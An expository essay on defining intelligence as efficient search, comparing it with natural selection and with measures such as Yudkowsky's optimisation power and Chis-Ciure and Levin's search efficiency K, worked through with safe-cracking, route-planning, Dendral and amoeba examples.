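# Intelligence as efficient search, and how it differs from evolution

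## What search is, and where the comparison with evolution began

Search means generating candidates from a set of possibilities and testing them until one is good enough. A chess player searches for a move, and a chemist searches for a drug. Many researchers in computing and psychology hold that intelligence is largely skill at search. In their view, an intelligent system finds good solutions among a very large number of possibilities with little effort because it has learned from experience where to look. Natural selection also produces good designs out of an enormous number of possible ones, but it has no foresight and nobody gave it a goal. People have compared the two processes since the nineteenth century and still disagree about how alike they are.

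### The parts of a search problem

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The possibilities are the 149 whole numbers in that range. The moves are ways of getting from one candidate to the next, such as counting upward from 51 or drawing a number at random. The test is a short calculation, and the budget is how many numbers the searcher can check before giving up. Counting upward finds the answer, 81, on the 31st try. Random drawing takes 149 tries on average if the searcher keeps no record of failures. Someone who notices that the answer must be a perfect square has only seven numbers to check, and 81 is the second.

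Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of artificial intelligence, put the idea in general terms in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published the following year. They argued that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. It is a problem because the generator does not immediately produce a candidate that passes the test. Any chess player can recognise checkmate, but no person or machine has a procedure that directly produces a winning strategy against every reply. Players therefore generate moves and judge them by rough measures that are often wrong.

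The time available matters as much as the test. With unlimited time, a searcher could eventually find any solution in a finite set by trying every candidate, in any order. When time is limited, it has to reach the good candidates early. Newell and Simon held that intelligence lies in choosing well what to do next.

### Combinatorial explosion

The order of search matters more in a larger set, and the number of possible combinations grows very fast as parts are added. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrated this with a safe whose lock has ten dials, each with 100 settings, which gives 100^10, or 10^20, possible combinations. A burglar who tries them one by one would need, on average, about half that many attempts, or 5 × 10^19. At one combination a second, this would take about 1.6 trillion years, more than a hundred times the age of the universe.

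Now suppose the safe is defective, and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting. The burglar can deal with the dials one at a time. Each needs about 50 tries, so the whole job takes about 500, or a little over eight minutes at the same pace. An eleventh dial would make the first search 100 times as long but add only 50 tries to the second. Computer scientists call the multiplying growth of the first search combinatorial explosion.

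The number of possibilities also grows exponentially when a search proceeds by steps. If every position in a game allows B moves, looking D moves ahead means considering B^D lines of play. Newell and Simon reported that the chess programs of their day sometimes grew trees of a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. The grandmasters looked about as far ahead, but they considered very few moves at each point, mostly the ones that mattered.

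With the safe, the saving is possible because the burglar can learn from a click that one part of the combination is right before finding the rest. Without the clicks, and with every combination equally likely, a clever burglar could do no better than a dull one. Newell and Simon made this a general condition. If solutions are scattered at random through a set, no searcher can outperform another except by luck. Intelligence can make a difference only if the set has some pattern and the searcher can detect it and then acts differently because of it. A deaf burglar can't detect the clicks, and one who hears a click but goes on turning the dial doesn't act on it.

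### Searching for a rule

The possibilities so far have been things to do or build, such as settings, moves and designs. A learner also searches a hypothesis space, which is the set of explanations, rules or programs it can consider. Suppose the burglar has opened five safes belonging to one family and written down the combinations. The candidates are now rules, such as that the family uses birthdays, or that it never sets two neighbouring dials to the same number. The burglar tests whether each rule fits the five combinations. A rule that passes shortens the next search through the settings. If the birthday rule passes, for example, the burglar tries birthdays first.

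A combination that opens a safe is correct, and the search is over, but a rule that fits five safes may fail on the sixth. Many rules will fit the same five, so something besides the evidence has to make the learner prefer one of them.

Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy a teacher or some other criterion. He expected many behaviours to be satisfactory, so he favoured random sampling over a systematic search, which might begin with an enormous stretch containing no solutions. Training a present-day neural network is also a search, through possible strengths for the connections between its units. At each step the training program calculates which small changes would reduce the network's error and makes them, rather than trying strengths in order or purely at random.

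Sometimes the most valuable thing to find is a new way of describing the problem. One puzzle asks whether 31 dominoes can exactly cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. The removed corners have the same colour, and each domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work. This argument makes it unnecessary to try every arrangement, but Newell and Simon pointed out that a solver still has to think of counting colours, which may take a search through possible representations. They said this kind of search was largely unexplored.

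### Thought and natural selection

The idea that thinking proceeds by trial and error predates Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2015), a set of slides by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, traces it to Alexander Bain's *The Senses and the Intellect*, published four years before Darwin's book.

Natural selection requires three conditions: organisms in a population vary, offspring inherit some of the differences from their parents, and some of those inherited differences affect how many offspring an organism leaves. Variants that help organisms survive and reproduce then tend to become more common over the generations, and new variation arises among their descendants. We can describe this process as a search in which the possibilities are combinations of genes, the moves are mutation and the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction,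 the test is survival and reproduction, and the budget is the number of organisms that live and die. The description is imperfect because a search ends when a candidate is good enough, and natural selection has no such stopping point.

Turing compared intellectual search with evolution in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report published only after his death. He distinguished three kinds of search. In an intellectual search, a brain looks for combinations with a desired property. In a genetical or evolutionary search, the combinations are of genes and the criterion is survival value. In a cultural search, the members of a community learn techniques from one another and occasionally add their own. Turing conjectured that intellectual activity consists mainly of search, and he thought the success of evolution gave this idea some support. The support is rather thin, because evolution's success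 shows that a search can produce very complex designs, but not whether brains work in the same way. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, a technique for breeding computer programs by simulated selection, reproduces Turing's conjecture and his passage on evolution.

Two years later, Turing (1950) was more interested in how an experimenter's search differs from evolution. He proposed to build a simple "child machine", educate it, and try one such machine after another until one learned well. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. But he expected the experimenter to be faster, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage. An experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can also probably think of a change that would fix it, whereas in evolution the right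 mutation has to occur by chance.

Simon put more weight on the likeness. He told a parable of two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes the watch from ten of the larger units, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1 percent for each part added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. Simon argued that stable intermediate forms help evolution in the same way that signs of progress, like the clicks of the safe, help a person solve a problem. He concluded that processes no more sophisticated than those of organic evolution are enough to explain how people make enormous problems manageable.

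He did not take the numbers seriously as biology. He noted that the safe example may exaggerate the saving, because it treats all arrangements as equally probable, and that the watchmaker example probably understates it. His own discussion also shows a gap in the analogy. People draw on feedback from the current attempt and on experience of earlier problems. He had a good evolutionary counterpart for feedback in the survival of stable forms, but the closest he could find for experience was reproduction, which copies what has already worked. Copying an old solution is much less than using it to decide what to try on a new problem, as Turing's experimenter does.

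### The heuristic search hypothesis

By the 1970s the idea had become a formal claim about minds and machines. Newell and Simon proposed in their heuristic search hypothesis that physical symbol systems (computers and, in their view, human minds) solve problems by generating symbol structures and progressively modifying them until one is a solution. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing what to try first or skip.

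Newell and Simon's simplest illustration is the equation AX + B = CX + D. One could try values of X until one worked. A student of algebra instead compares the equation with the form the answer must have, X = something, and removes the differences one at a time by subtracting CX from both sides, subtracting B, and dividing by A − C. Every step leads towards the solution. Newell and Simon concluded that search is fundamental to intelligent problem solving but that the amount of search does not measure intelligence, which they admitted sounds paradoxical. A problem is hard because solving it would take a great deal of search if the solver knew less.

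They presented the hypothesis as an empirical generalisation from about twenty years of programs, most of which performed no better than competent amateurs. Its record has been mixed. They thought brute force was an unpromising route to good chess, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion while examining about 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue also used elaborate rules to evaluate positions and abandoned lines of play that could not affect its choice, though, so its search was hardly blind.

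### What "blind" means

Much of the argument over evolution and thought depends on the meaning of "blind", which people use in at least three senses. It can mean *without foresight*, when nothing in the process represents where a change will lead. It can mean *random with respect to usefulness*, when a change is no more likely to occur because it would help. Or it can mean *uniformly random*, when every possible change is equally likely.

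A loaded die comes up six too often, but no more often when the player needs a six. Mutation is similar. Some changes to DNA are far more common than others, and biologists who call mutation random do not deny this. They normally mean that mutation lacks foresight and is random with respect to usefulness, and unequal rates do not contradict either claim.

An animal can also favour useful choices without foreseeing their results. A rat that has found food several times in the left arm of a maze will tend to turn left again, and it need not picture the food to do so.

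Blind variation also does not make a search blind. In a blind search, nothing already learned about the problem affects what is tried next. Suppose the burglar at the clicking safe spins each dial at random, with no memory of the settings that failed, and leaves the dial alone once it clicks. Every spin is blind, but the job takes only about 1,000 spins on average, because the burglar keeps each success and builds on it. Inheritance and selection can preserve and build on mutations in the same way, provided that the partial solutions are already of some use to the organism. Whether they are is a biological question that the safe example cannot answer.

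The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that creative thought also works by blind variation and selective retention. Half a century later the dispute was still unresolved, and Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggested that neither side had properly defined its terms. He proposed describing each idea by how likely the thinker was to produce it, how useful it turned out to be, and how much the thinker knew of its usefulness beforehand, which makes blindness a matter of degree. An obvious objection to Campbell is that people seldom try things at random, because they have expectations about what will work. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, an essay in Campbell's tradition, argues that these expectations themselves come from earlier trial and error. That may be how people got the knowledge, but they are not searching blindly when they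 use it. For example, a burglar who discovered by luck that a safe's dials click can listen for the clicks next time.

This leaves two questions open. The first is whether learning to search efficiently is enough for intelligence. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, come close to saying that efficient search is enough, since they measure the intelligence of living things, including amoebae, by how much less effort each needs than a random walk would. The second is whether the process must have an objective. Newell and Simon required one, because they measured a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve "stated ends". Nobody has stated any ends for natural selection, so by that measure it would not count as intelligent, however good its designs were.

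## The case for defining intelligence as efficient search

Defining intelligence as the ability to find good solutions ignores how much search those solutions take. Suppose a driver has 20 parcels to deliver to different addresses and wants the shortest route. She can visit the addresses in 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, different orders. A computer that measures every one is certain to find the shortest, but at a million routes a second it would need about 77,000 years. An experienced dispatcher sketches a route in five minutes that is a few percent longer. If only the result counts, the computer is more intelligent than the dispatcher.

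If we rate a process only by its results and ignore the time, trials and resources it used, the best method is usually exhaustive search, as Tim Tyler pointed out in a comment on *Optimization* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. A definition of intelligence as skill at search therefore has to account for these. Some researchers have added breadth and the ability to learn, and they disagree about which of these are essential.

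### Charging for effort

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, the computer scientists Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) described intelligence as the power to "rapidly find an adequate solution" in a search space that looks immense to observers beforehand. Under this definition, the dispatcher's solution can be a few percent worse than the best one and still be adequate, but a search that takes 77,000 years is too slow.

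Their main example was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and others at Stanford built to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For the formula C20H43N, there were 42,867,912 conceivable arrangements of the atoms. Rules about how many bonds each kind of atom forms cut the list to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrograph, which weighs fragments of a molecule, cut it to 1,284,792, and basic chemistry cut it to 1,074,648. Then rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance, another laboratory technique, left one. These last rules shrank the list by a factor of about a million, compared with about 40 for all the earlier steps combined. Some pieces of knowledge therefore save much more searching than others.

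Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked that a machine with 43 million processors could make a blind search 43 million times faster, and that someone might own one by 1995. In 1965, researchers could already ask chemists how they solved search problems in chemistry and write down the answers. From a program built on such answers, and from similar programs, Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that competence comes mainly from specific knowledge.

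The reference to observers makes their definition awkward. The space does not look immense to a chemist who knows all the rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum saw this and joked that intelligence is "in the eye of the (uninformed) beholder". Taken literally, their definition would make the same performance more or less intelligent depending on who was watching. The difficulty shrinks if everyone uses the same baseline, such as a search that tries the 42,867,912 structures in arbitrary order.

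### Breadth

Dendral could do nothing except chemistry. Lenat and Feigenbaum conceded that such programs, which they called expert systems, failed abruptly when a problem fell outside their subject. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. People fail more gradually because they have other knowledge to fall back on. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try general electronics, then an analogy with water, which suggests checking for a leak, and finally hitting it. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed that intelligent performance often depends on such general knowledge and on analogies with distant subjects. They called this a hypothesis because they had less evidence for it than for the value of specific knowledge, and they did not include it in their definition.

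In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky summed up his own view of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and named Lenat and Feigenbaum's definition as one of the closest to it. He used "optimization" to mean bringing about outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. He also wanted to give credit for solutions that a narrow test would forbid. A player who takes the opponent's queen off the board by hand has broken the rules of chess, but the equivalent move outside a game may be creative.

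Chess also shows why breadth matters. Legg and Hutter (2007) observed in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. The two were close rivals at standard chess, so a test confined to that game would not reveal this difference.

Yudkowsky had more trouble measuring efficiency. He had suggested dividing what a mind achieves by the resources it uses, but the economist Robin Hanson replied that this made little sense. Suppose one mind makes a trillion calculations, and another achieves twice as much with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind may well be better designed, since the second half of an improvement is often harder to get than the first. Hanson proposed using a production function from economics, which describes how output on a task depends on all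 the inputs. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted to assess a mind without assuming what it was trying to produce or how much each of its resources was worth. Market prices could put memory and computing time on one scale, but they would be a poor guide to value if the traders were foolish.

Yudkowsky conceded that dividing achievement by resources was naive and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering. Under that ordering, a mind that achieves more than another with the same resources is more intelligent, but if it also uses more resources, there may be no answer. This is much less informative than a score, but it is enough for the comparison he cared about most, between human engineers and natural selection. He argued that engineers would far outdo natural selection if they had its 3.85 billion years and could run as many experiments as it did, which he put at 10^44. Nobody can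 test that claim, though it seems plausible that engineers would achieve something in that time.

### Learning where to look

Neither of these definitions covers where the shortcuts come from. Chemists gave Dendral its rules, and it would have kept using the same ones indefinitely. In *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016), of the Prague company GoodAI, centred their definition on acquiring shortcuts. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire skills that narrow a search, diversify it and steer it towards more promising areas.

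The dispatcher narrows her search when she refuses to consider routes that cross the river more than twice. She diversifies it when she sketches a very different route after adjusting one for a while, in case the first was a poor place to start. She steers it by first trying the routes that finish near the depot. Diversifying works against narrowing, but a searcher needs some of it because a rule that excludes most of the space may also exclude the solution.

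Rosa and Feyereisl used "skill" to mean any assumption about a problem that helps a search in these ways, even if it is not always right. They listed ability, heuristic, behaviour, strategy, solution, algorithm, shortcut, trick and approximation as synonyms. Detecting an edge in a picture and understanding a language are both skills. Programmers may build in a few skills, much as evolution gave people some general predispositions, but a system must learn most of them because no designer can foresee every situation. Skills can also help in finding more skills, as learning to read does for people. GoodAI's *Framework*, a short public statement of the same ideas, mentions heuristics that make the search for further heuristics more efficient.

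They thought such a system should learn gradually. They imagined asking a newborn child to get to an airport. She has almost no chance, because there are far too many things she could do. If she first learns to crawl, then to walk and open doors, she can use those abilities to look for the airport, and she is more likely to walk there than to try to invent a way of flying. Her parents can teach her to walk without knowing about the airport, just as they would teach a child who was going to become a dentist.

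This shortens the search in the same way as the clicking dials on the safe, since the child can learn to walk before she knows anything about doors. It also requires a sign of progress, like the click. A child who manages three steps can tell that she has made progress, but many useful abilities bring no reward until much later, and a teacher has to supply the encouragement. Rosa and Feyereisl called this guided learning and considered it extremely important. A teacher passes on what other people have already discovered and keeps the learner away from areas they have found useless or dangerous.

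Teaching makes it hard to tell how much of a learner's efficiency is her own. A child can learn arithmetic in a few years partly because other people spent centuries searching for good methods of calculation, and because her teacher chose the order of the lessons. Rosa and Feyereisl were trying to build intelligent machines quickly, so they had no reason to care whether the learner or someone else had done the searching. Anyone who wants to compare two learners has to give them the same teaching or allow for the difference.

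Their framework was a research programme, and they called its definitions informal. Rosa (2017), in *The 5 Million Dollar General AI Challenge*, announced a contest whose first round would reward learning new tasks efficiently, with as little data and computing as possible, more than getting the highest score on any particular task.

### Success without a charge for computation

Legg and Hutter took nearly the opposite view of resources. They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts and receives signals back, including a reward that shows how well it is doing. The more reward it can expect across many environments, the more intelligent it is, regardless of how it works inside.

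They considered several definitions that mention limited resources and called the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent has them and a definition need not mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent just because they used so much computing power. They also imagined a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person. Its smaller brain would not lead us to call it more intelligent than the person.

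The rat example is a good argument against dividing by brain size when measuring intelligence. It is less persuasive against counting time or failed attempts against an agent, because we would not consider a rat our equal if it needed a thousand years to solve each problem. Legg and Hutter partly agreed, writing that solving a hard problem in the very long run might take little intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions could be enough. Their measure also penalises slow learning, because an agent that spends a long time on failed actions may collect less reward.

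So their measure penalizes the use of experience but not computation. An agent that tries every key in a lock loses time it could have spent collecting rewards, while one that simulates every key before moving loses nothing, however long the simulation takes. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, considers every possible future interaction before each action, and no real computer could run it. It is in effect doing an exhaustive search, which Lenat and Feigenbaum would see as a sign that something had gone wrong.

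| | Charges for | Breadth | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat and Feigenbaum | Time | Separate hypothesis | Not required |
| Yudkowsky | Resources in general | Required | Not required by name |
| Rosa and Feyereisl | Time and other resources | Preferred | Required |
| Legg and Hutter | Experience, not computation | Required | Rewarded indirectly |

### Four hard cases

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a table. Legg and Hutter replied that if such a machine could succeed in a wide range of environments, they would not care how absurdly inefficient it was. Whether a definition that counts effort excludes the machine depends on the kind of effort it counts. Suppose the table covers every conversation of 100 words in a vocabulary of 1,000, so it has 10^300 entries. If they are in alphabetical order, the machine can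 find the right one in about 1,000 steps by repeatedly halving the part of the table it has left to search. That is very fast, so the machine seems to satisfy Lenat and Feigenbaum's definition.

Counting memory use does exclude the lookup table, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Even if memory were ignored, the machine would still fail Rosa and Feyereisl's requirement. Its replies might imitate those of a person learning a new game, but it would gain no shortcut from the lesson, and its next reply would take as much work as the last, because the searching was done by whoever filled in the table. Smaller stores of answers are harder to dismiss, and modern neural networks can play strong chess without looking ahead.

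A prospector rich enough to drill 10,000 wells at once might find oil in a week. A geologist with a small budget might study the rocks, drill three wells and also find oil in a week. Judged on speed alone, they look equally good, and the geologist does better only if we count the total resources each used. In the discussion of *Optimization*, one reader made a similar point with two identical computers buried on the moon, only one of which has enough energy to get itself out. The extra energy lets that computer do more but doesn't make it more intelligent. Another reader objected that, if intelligence meant the power to shape the world, a man would become less intelligent by losing his limbs. Yudkowsky replied that the man loses power, and that intelligence is how efficiently he uses whatever he has left.

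The same issue arises when a fast computer uses a poor method. Given Dendral's problem, the imaginary machine with 43 million processors may find the structure as soon as Dendral does by checking all the candidates at once. They would take the same time, though Dendral checks far fewer candidates. Legg and Hutter would treat them as equals on this problem, which seems reasonable to anybody who only wants the structure. But a slightly larger molecule may have a hundred times as many arrangements, and the fast machine would then need a hundred times as many processors to finish in the same time.

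The last case is a doctor who can form no new lasting memories after a brain injury. She still recognises hundreds of diseases at a glance, so she searches very efficiently over a fairly wide domain. Lenat and Feigenbaum could call her intelligent without hesitation. By Rosa and Feyereisl's definition, she has lost much of her intelligence but kept what it produced. Legg and Hutter discussed the related question of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and traced the disagreement to when ability is judged. An adult can do more today, but a child may be able to do more after a period of learning. They regarded the ability to deal with a hard problem immediately as a matter of experience.

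Ordinary usage does not settle the doctor's case, and perhaps it doesn't need to. "Intelligent" can describe how well someone finds solutions now or how well she improves at finding them. The two usually go together in people, which may be why we have one word for both. But a machine can easily have one without the other, as when a chess program plays superbly but never learns from its games.

### Is everything a search?

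Rosa (2017) wrote that all problems can be seen as problems of search and optimisation. A critic could object that a ball rolling into a valley also "searches" for the lowest point, and a river for the sea, and that if the word fits everything, calling thought a search tells us nothing about thought.

Hanson raised a version of the complaint about preferences in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He said that with enough freedom to invent preferences, we could explain any behaviour as an attempt to satisfy them, although this seldom seemed to cause trouble in practice. Yudkowsky answered that describing something as having preferences is justified when it helps us predict what will happen. Saying that a lottery "wanted" the winning numbers doesn't help, because we can only say which numbers it wanted after the draw. But if we know that a chess player wants to win, we can predict the result of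 a game against a beginner even when we can't predict the moves. This test leaves open whether the player has to represent the goal internally.

This reply answers Hanson better than it answers the original critic, because we can predict very well where the ball will end up. A better answer is that the interesting claim is that intelligent systems search far less than an uninformed searcher would because of what they have learned, not merely that thinking is a search. The ball doesn't meet this condition, because a thousand earlier trips into the valley do nothing to improve the next one.

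The same worry applies to Rosa and Feyereisl's idea of a skill. If anything that helps a search is a skill, then intelligent systems have skills almost by definition. To make a real claim, one has to name the skill and show that the search is longer without it. Lenat and Feigenbaum do this well for Dendral by giving the number of candidates left after each kind of knowledge is applied.

### Choosing the problem

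A second criticism is that, although people do search, the clever part comes earlier. Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves argued that some minimum of knowledge is needed even to state a problem, and that representing the problem well makes it much easier to solve. The puzzle of the 31 dominoes becomes trivial once somebody thinks of counting colours. If intelligence mostly consists of finding such representations, the efficiency of the search that follows may measure very little of it.

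Defenders can reply that finding a representation is also a search, as Newell and Simon thought. Legg gave this reply some support in the discussion of *Optimization*. Any hard search becomes easy if we first rank the possibilities by merit, because we can then pick the top one, but ranking them already solves the problem. We should therefore add the effort of changing a problem to the effort of solving it, and credit the person who thought of counting colours for the effort saved.

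This accounting is fair but difficult to apply. We can count the possible arrangements of the atoms in C20H43N, but nobody knows how many ways there are to look at a puzzle, or how long an uninformed thinker would take to find a good one. Reframing is plausibly an efficient search, but we can't say how efficient without an estimate of this kind.

The definition has even more trouble explaining how people choose their goals. A commenter called Roko argued that optimisation takes place over a known set of states, whereas people come to value things they could not previously have conceived of. A three-year-old, for example, cannot state an ambition to achieve mathematical elegance. Yudkowsky answered that new knowledge mostly reveals new routes to old goals. People who dig for geothermal energy to light their homes want the same thing the candle-makers wanted. This accounts well for new means,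 but not for the mathematician who comes to value elegance, which seems to be a new goal. A theory of search may therefore explain how people pursue goals better than it explains how they acquire them.

### What the learner already knows

The requirement to learn efficiently is hard to apply because how fast someone learns depends partly on what they already know. A fluent Spanish speaker will learn Italian faster than someone who speaks only Japanese, but this isn't evidence of greater intelligence. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) examined six definitions that might apply to both humans and machines. One of them, which Chen associates with the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning. Chen objected that this definition makes sense only if the learners have equal prior knowledge and computing resources, which they almost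 never do.

Chen also cited research in which children learn better than adults. If intelligence were learning efficiency, people would become less intelligent as they grew up, which is not what we normally mean by the word. Another problem, Chen argued, is that this definition would make a computer far more intelligent than a person, because a computer can take in hundreds of thousands of examples in a short time.

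The argument about machines depends on measuring efficiency by time. A program that needs 100,000 pictures to learn to recognise a giraffe may be faster than a child who needs three, but the child uses examples more efficiently. The argument about children is also weaker than it looks, because adults learn many things faster than children do. A physicist's earlier learning lets her understand in an afternoon a new result that would take a bright ten-year-old a decade.

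Rosa and Feyereisl would regard her advantage as a central feature of intelligence, since they wanted each skill to make the next one easier to learn. *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, an essay preserved in an archive of the computer scientist Seymour Papert's work, suggests that very intelligent people may owe their ability to the way their particular knowledge is organised, and that their general methods may be no more powerful than anyone else's. If so, a test that removed the effects of knowledge would remove much of what makes them intelligent. The Spanish speaker still shouldn't get extra marks for Italian, so how to treat prior knowledge depends on the purpose of the comparison. An employer wants to know what someone can do with everything she has learned, whereas a researcher comparing methods of learning has to hold prior knowledge fixed.

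Chen's last criticism would still apply if two students began with identical knowledge. One learns quickly at first but slows down after mastering 90 percent of a subject, while the other starts slowly but is faster over the last 10 percent. Learning efficiency does not determine which is more intelligent unless someone decides how much of the subject they have to learn. Chen preferred to define intelligence as the ability to make accurate predictions and benefit from them, but students may also improve at prediction at different rates, so this definition does not remove the problem. Yudkowsky's partial ordering handles it better. A student who is ahead at every stage is the more efficient learner, but if the two learning curves cross, neither student ranks above the other overall.

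## Measuring the efficiency of a search

A partial ordering can show that one searcher is better than another, but not by how much. Researchers have proposed several numerical measures of the difference. These measures count different things, so the same search can score high on one and zero on another.

### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's measure depends only on the result. To calculate it, we need a set of possible outcomes and an order of preference among them. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky counted the outcomes at least as good as the one reached and divided by the number of all outcomes. This gives the chance that a random draw would do as well. Taking a logarithm turns it into bits:

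optimisation power = −log2 (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

An outcome scores 3 bits if one random draw in eight would match it, and about 20 bits if one in a million would.

Only one of the 10^20 combinations opens Simon's safe, so opening it scores about 66 bits. The score is the same for a burglar who listens for the clicks, a burglar who tries combinations for a trillion years, and the owner, who reads the combination off a card. If only one route in a billion is as short as the one the dispatcher sketches in five minutes, her route scores about 30 bits. The computer that takes 77,000 years to find the shortest route scores about 60.

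One commenter on the essay complained that the measure doesn't include the number of trials and seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem. Both points are correct. An eleventh dial on the safe would add 6.6 bits, even if the burglar opened it in exactly the same way. Another commenter asked whether finding the highest of many peaks should count for more than climbing a single hill in a space of the same size. Yudkowsky answered that this was a question about effort, and that he was measuring only how small a target the process had hit. He also thought effort depended on who was searching, since a problem that is trivial for one mind may be too hard for another.

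The measure also needs a preference that wasn't invented to fit the result, as it would be if we said a lottery wanted its winning numbers. To rule out such inventions, Yudkowsky requires that assuming a mind with certain wants make our description of what happens shorter. If 30 coin tosses give an irregular sequence, a wish for exactly that sequence takes as long to describe as the sequence itself, so assuming the wish shortens nothing. If all 30 tosses land heads, the wish can be described briefly, but "the coin always lands heads" is just as short and involves no mind.

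Even when the preference is genuine, a high score is not always evidence that something was optimising. One commenter gave the hypothetical example of knowing that any optimiser would score at least 100 bits. A score of 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would produce a result at least that good only once in 1,024 attempts.

### Dividing by the cost of a blind search

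Chis-Ciure and Levin compare costs. Their search efficiency, K, is

K = log10 (cost of a blind search ÷ cost of the search under study)

A searcher with a K of zero does no better than chance, and one with a negative K does worse. Each additional unit of K cuts the effort needed to a tenth.

The comparison only makes sense if both searchers face the same problem, so Chis-Ciure and Levin first describe the problem in five parts. They took the general scheme from Newell and Simon and gave more prominence to the last three parts:

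- The states are the situations the searcher can be in. For the safe, they are the 10^20 settings of the dials.
- The operators are the available moves, each with a cost. Here they are turns of a dial.
- The constraints rule out impossible moves, such as turning a dial that has jammed.
- The evaluation scores each state by how good it is. The clicks give the burglar part of this score before the safe opens.
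- The horizon is how many moves ahead the searcher looks. The burglar needs to look only one turn ahead.

The blind searcher has the same states, moves, costs and constraints, but moves at random.

Opening the safe takes 5 × 10^19 tries without using the clicks and 500 with them. The ratio is 10^17, so the burglar who uses the clicks has a K of 17. A burglar who ignores them and tries every combination in order has a K of zero, although both burglars get 66 bits of optimisation power.

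If every try takes the same effort and the blind searcher draws at random, K converted to bits equals the optimisation power minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tries. For the safe, this is 66 bits minus about 9, or about 57 bits. One unit of K is 3.32 bits, so K is again about 17.

But a burglar can have a K of 17 on every safe without learning anything from one to the next. The hundredth safe takes him about 500 tries, just like the first. Rosa and Feyereisl's definition requires a system to acquire shortcuts, so under it the later safes would be no evidence of intelligence.

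K also depends on the size of the problem, although dividing by the blind cost is meant to adjust for difficulty automatically. Adding an eleventh dial to the safe raises the burglar's K from 17 to almost 19, and with a hundred dials it would be 196. A bigger safe therefore makes him look more intelligent, even though his hearing and method haven't changed. This makes K most useful for comparing two searchers on the same problem.

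Chis-Ciure and Levin also point out that K adds up across the stages of a search, provided that the overall saving is the product of the savings at each stage. This condition is demanding because the work done in successive stages usually adds rather than multiplies. The safe doesn't meet it. The burglar tries about 50 settings on each dial before he hears the click, as many as a blind search of that dial would take. K is therefore zero for each of the ten dials but 17 for the whole safe, and the whole saving comes from being able to treat the dials separately.

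### The amoeba

Chis-Ciure and Levin calculated K for two living things. The simpler is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba that lives in soil and crawls by pushing out bulges called pseudopods. It can follow a chemical signal, cyclic AMP, towards its source. They imagined a cell that has to travel ten times its own length, or 100 micrometres, to a patch of food. (Starving amoebae actually release cyclic AMP to find one another, so the patch would more likely be other amoebae, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.)

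The time for the blind search comes from a formula for diffusion. A cell with no signal wanders, and the time it needs to cover a distance is roughly the square of that distance divided by a coefficient that describes how freely it wanders. The coefficient is 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, so covering 100 micrometres takes 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. A cell that follows the signal is assumed to take 100 seconds. The ratio is therefore 150 to 200, and K is 2.18 to 2.30.

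The 100 seconds looks too short. It implies a speed of 60 micrometres a minute, while biologists usually report speeds of around 10 for this species. Chis-Ciure and Levin themselves say the cell produces a pseudopod about 3 micrometres long roughly every 15 seconds. Even if each one carried the cell forward by its full length, the cell would cover only 12 micrometres a minute and need about 500 seconds. K would then be about 1.5, which means the cell is 30 to 40 times as fast as a wandering one.

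The estimated time for a blind search is uncertain too. Chis-Ciure and Levin note that another common version of the formula would halve it and lower K by 0.3, which they rightly regard as a small change. A larger problem is that the formula estimates how long a wandering cell takes to get 100 micrometres from its starting point in *any* direction. Reaching one particular patch takes much longer, because most directions are wrong, and the time depends on how far the cell can stray.

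Suppose the patch is 20 micrometres wide and lies in the middle of a round dish 2 millimetres across. A cell that starts 100 micrometres from the centre and wanders at random would take about 23 days on average to reach it. With the slower crawling speed, K would be about 3.6. In a dish ten times as wide, the wandering cell would take a hundred times as long, while the cell that follows the signal would crawl in the same way as before, so K would be about 5.6.

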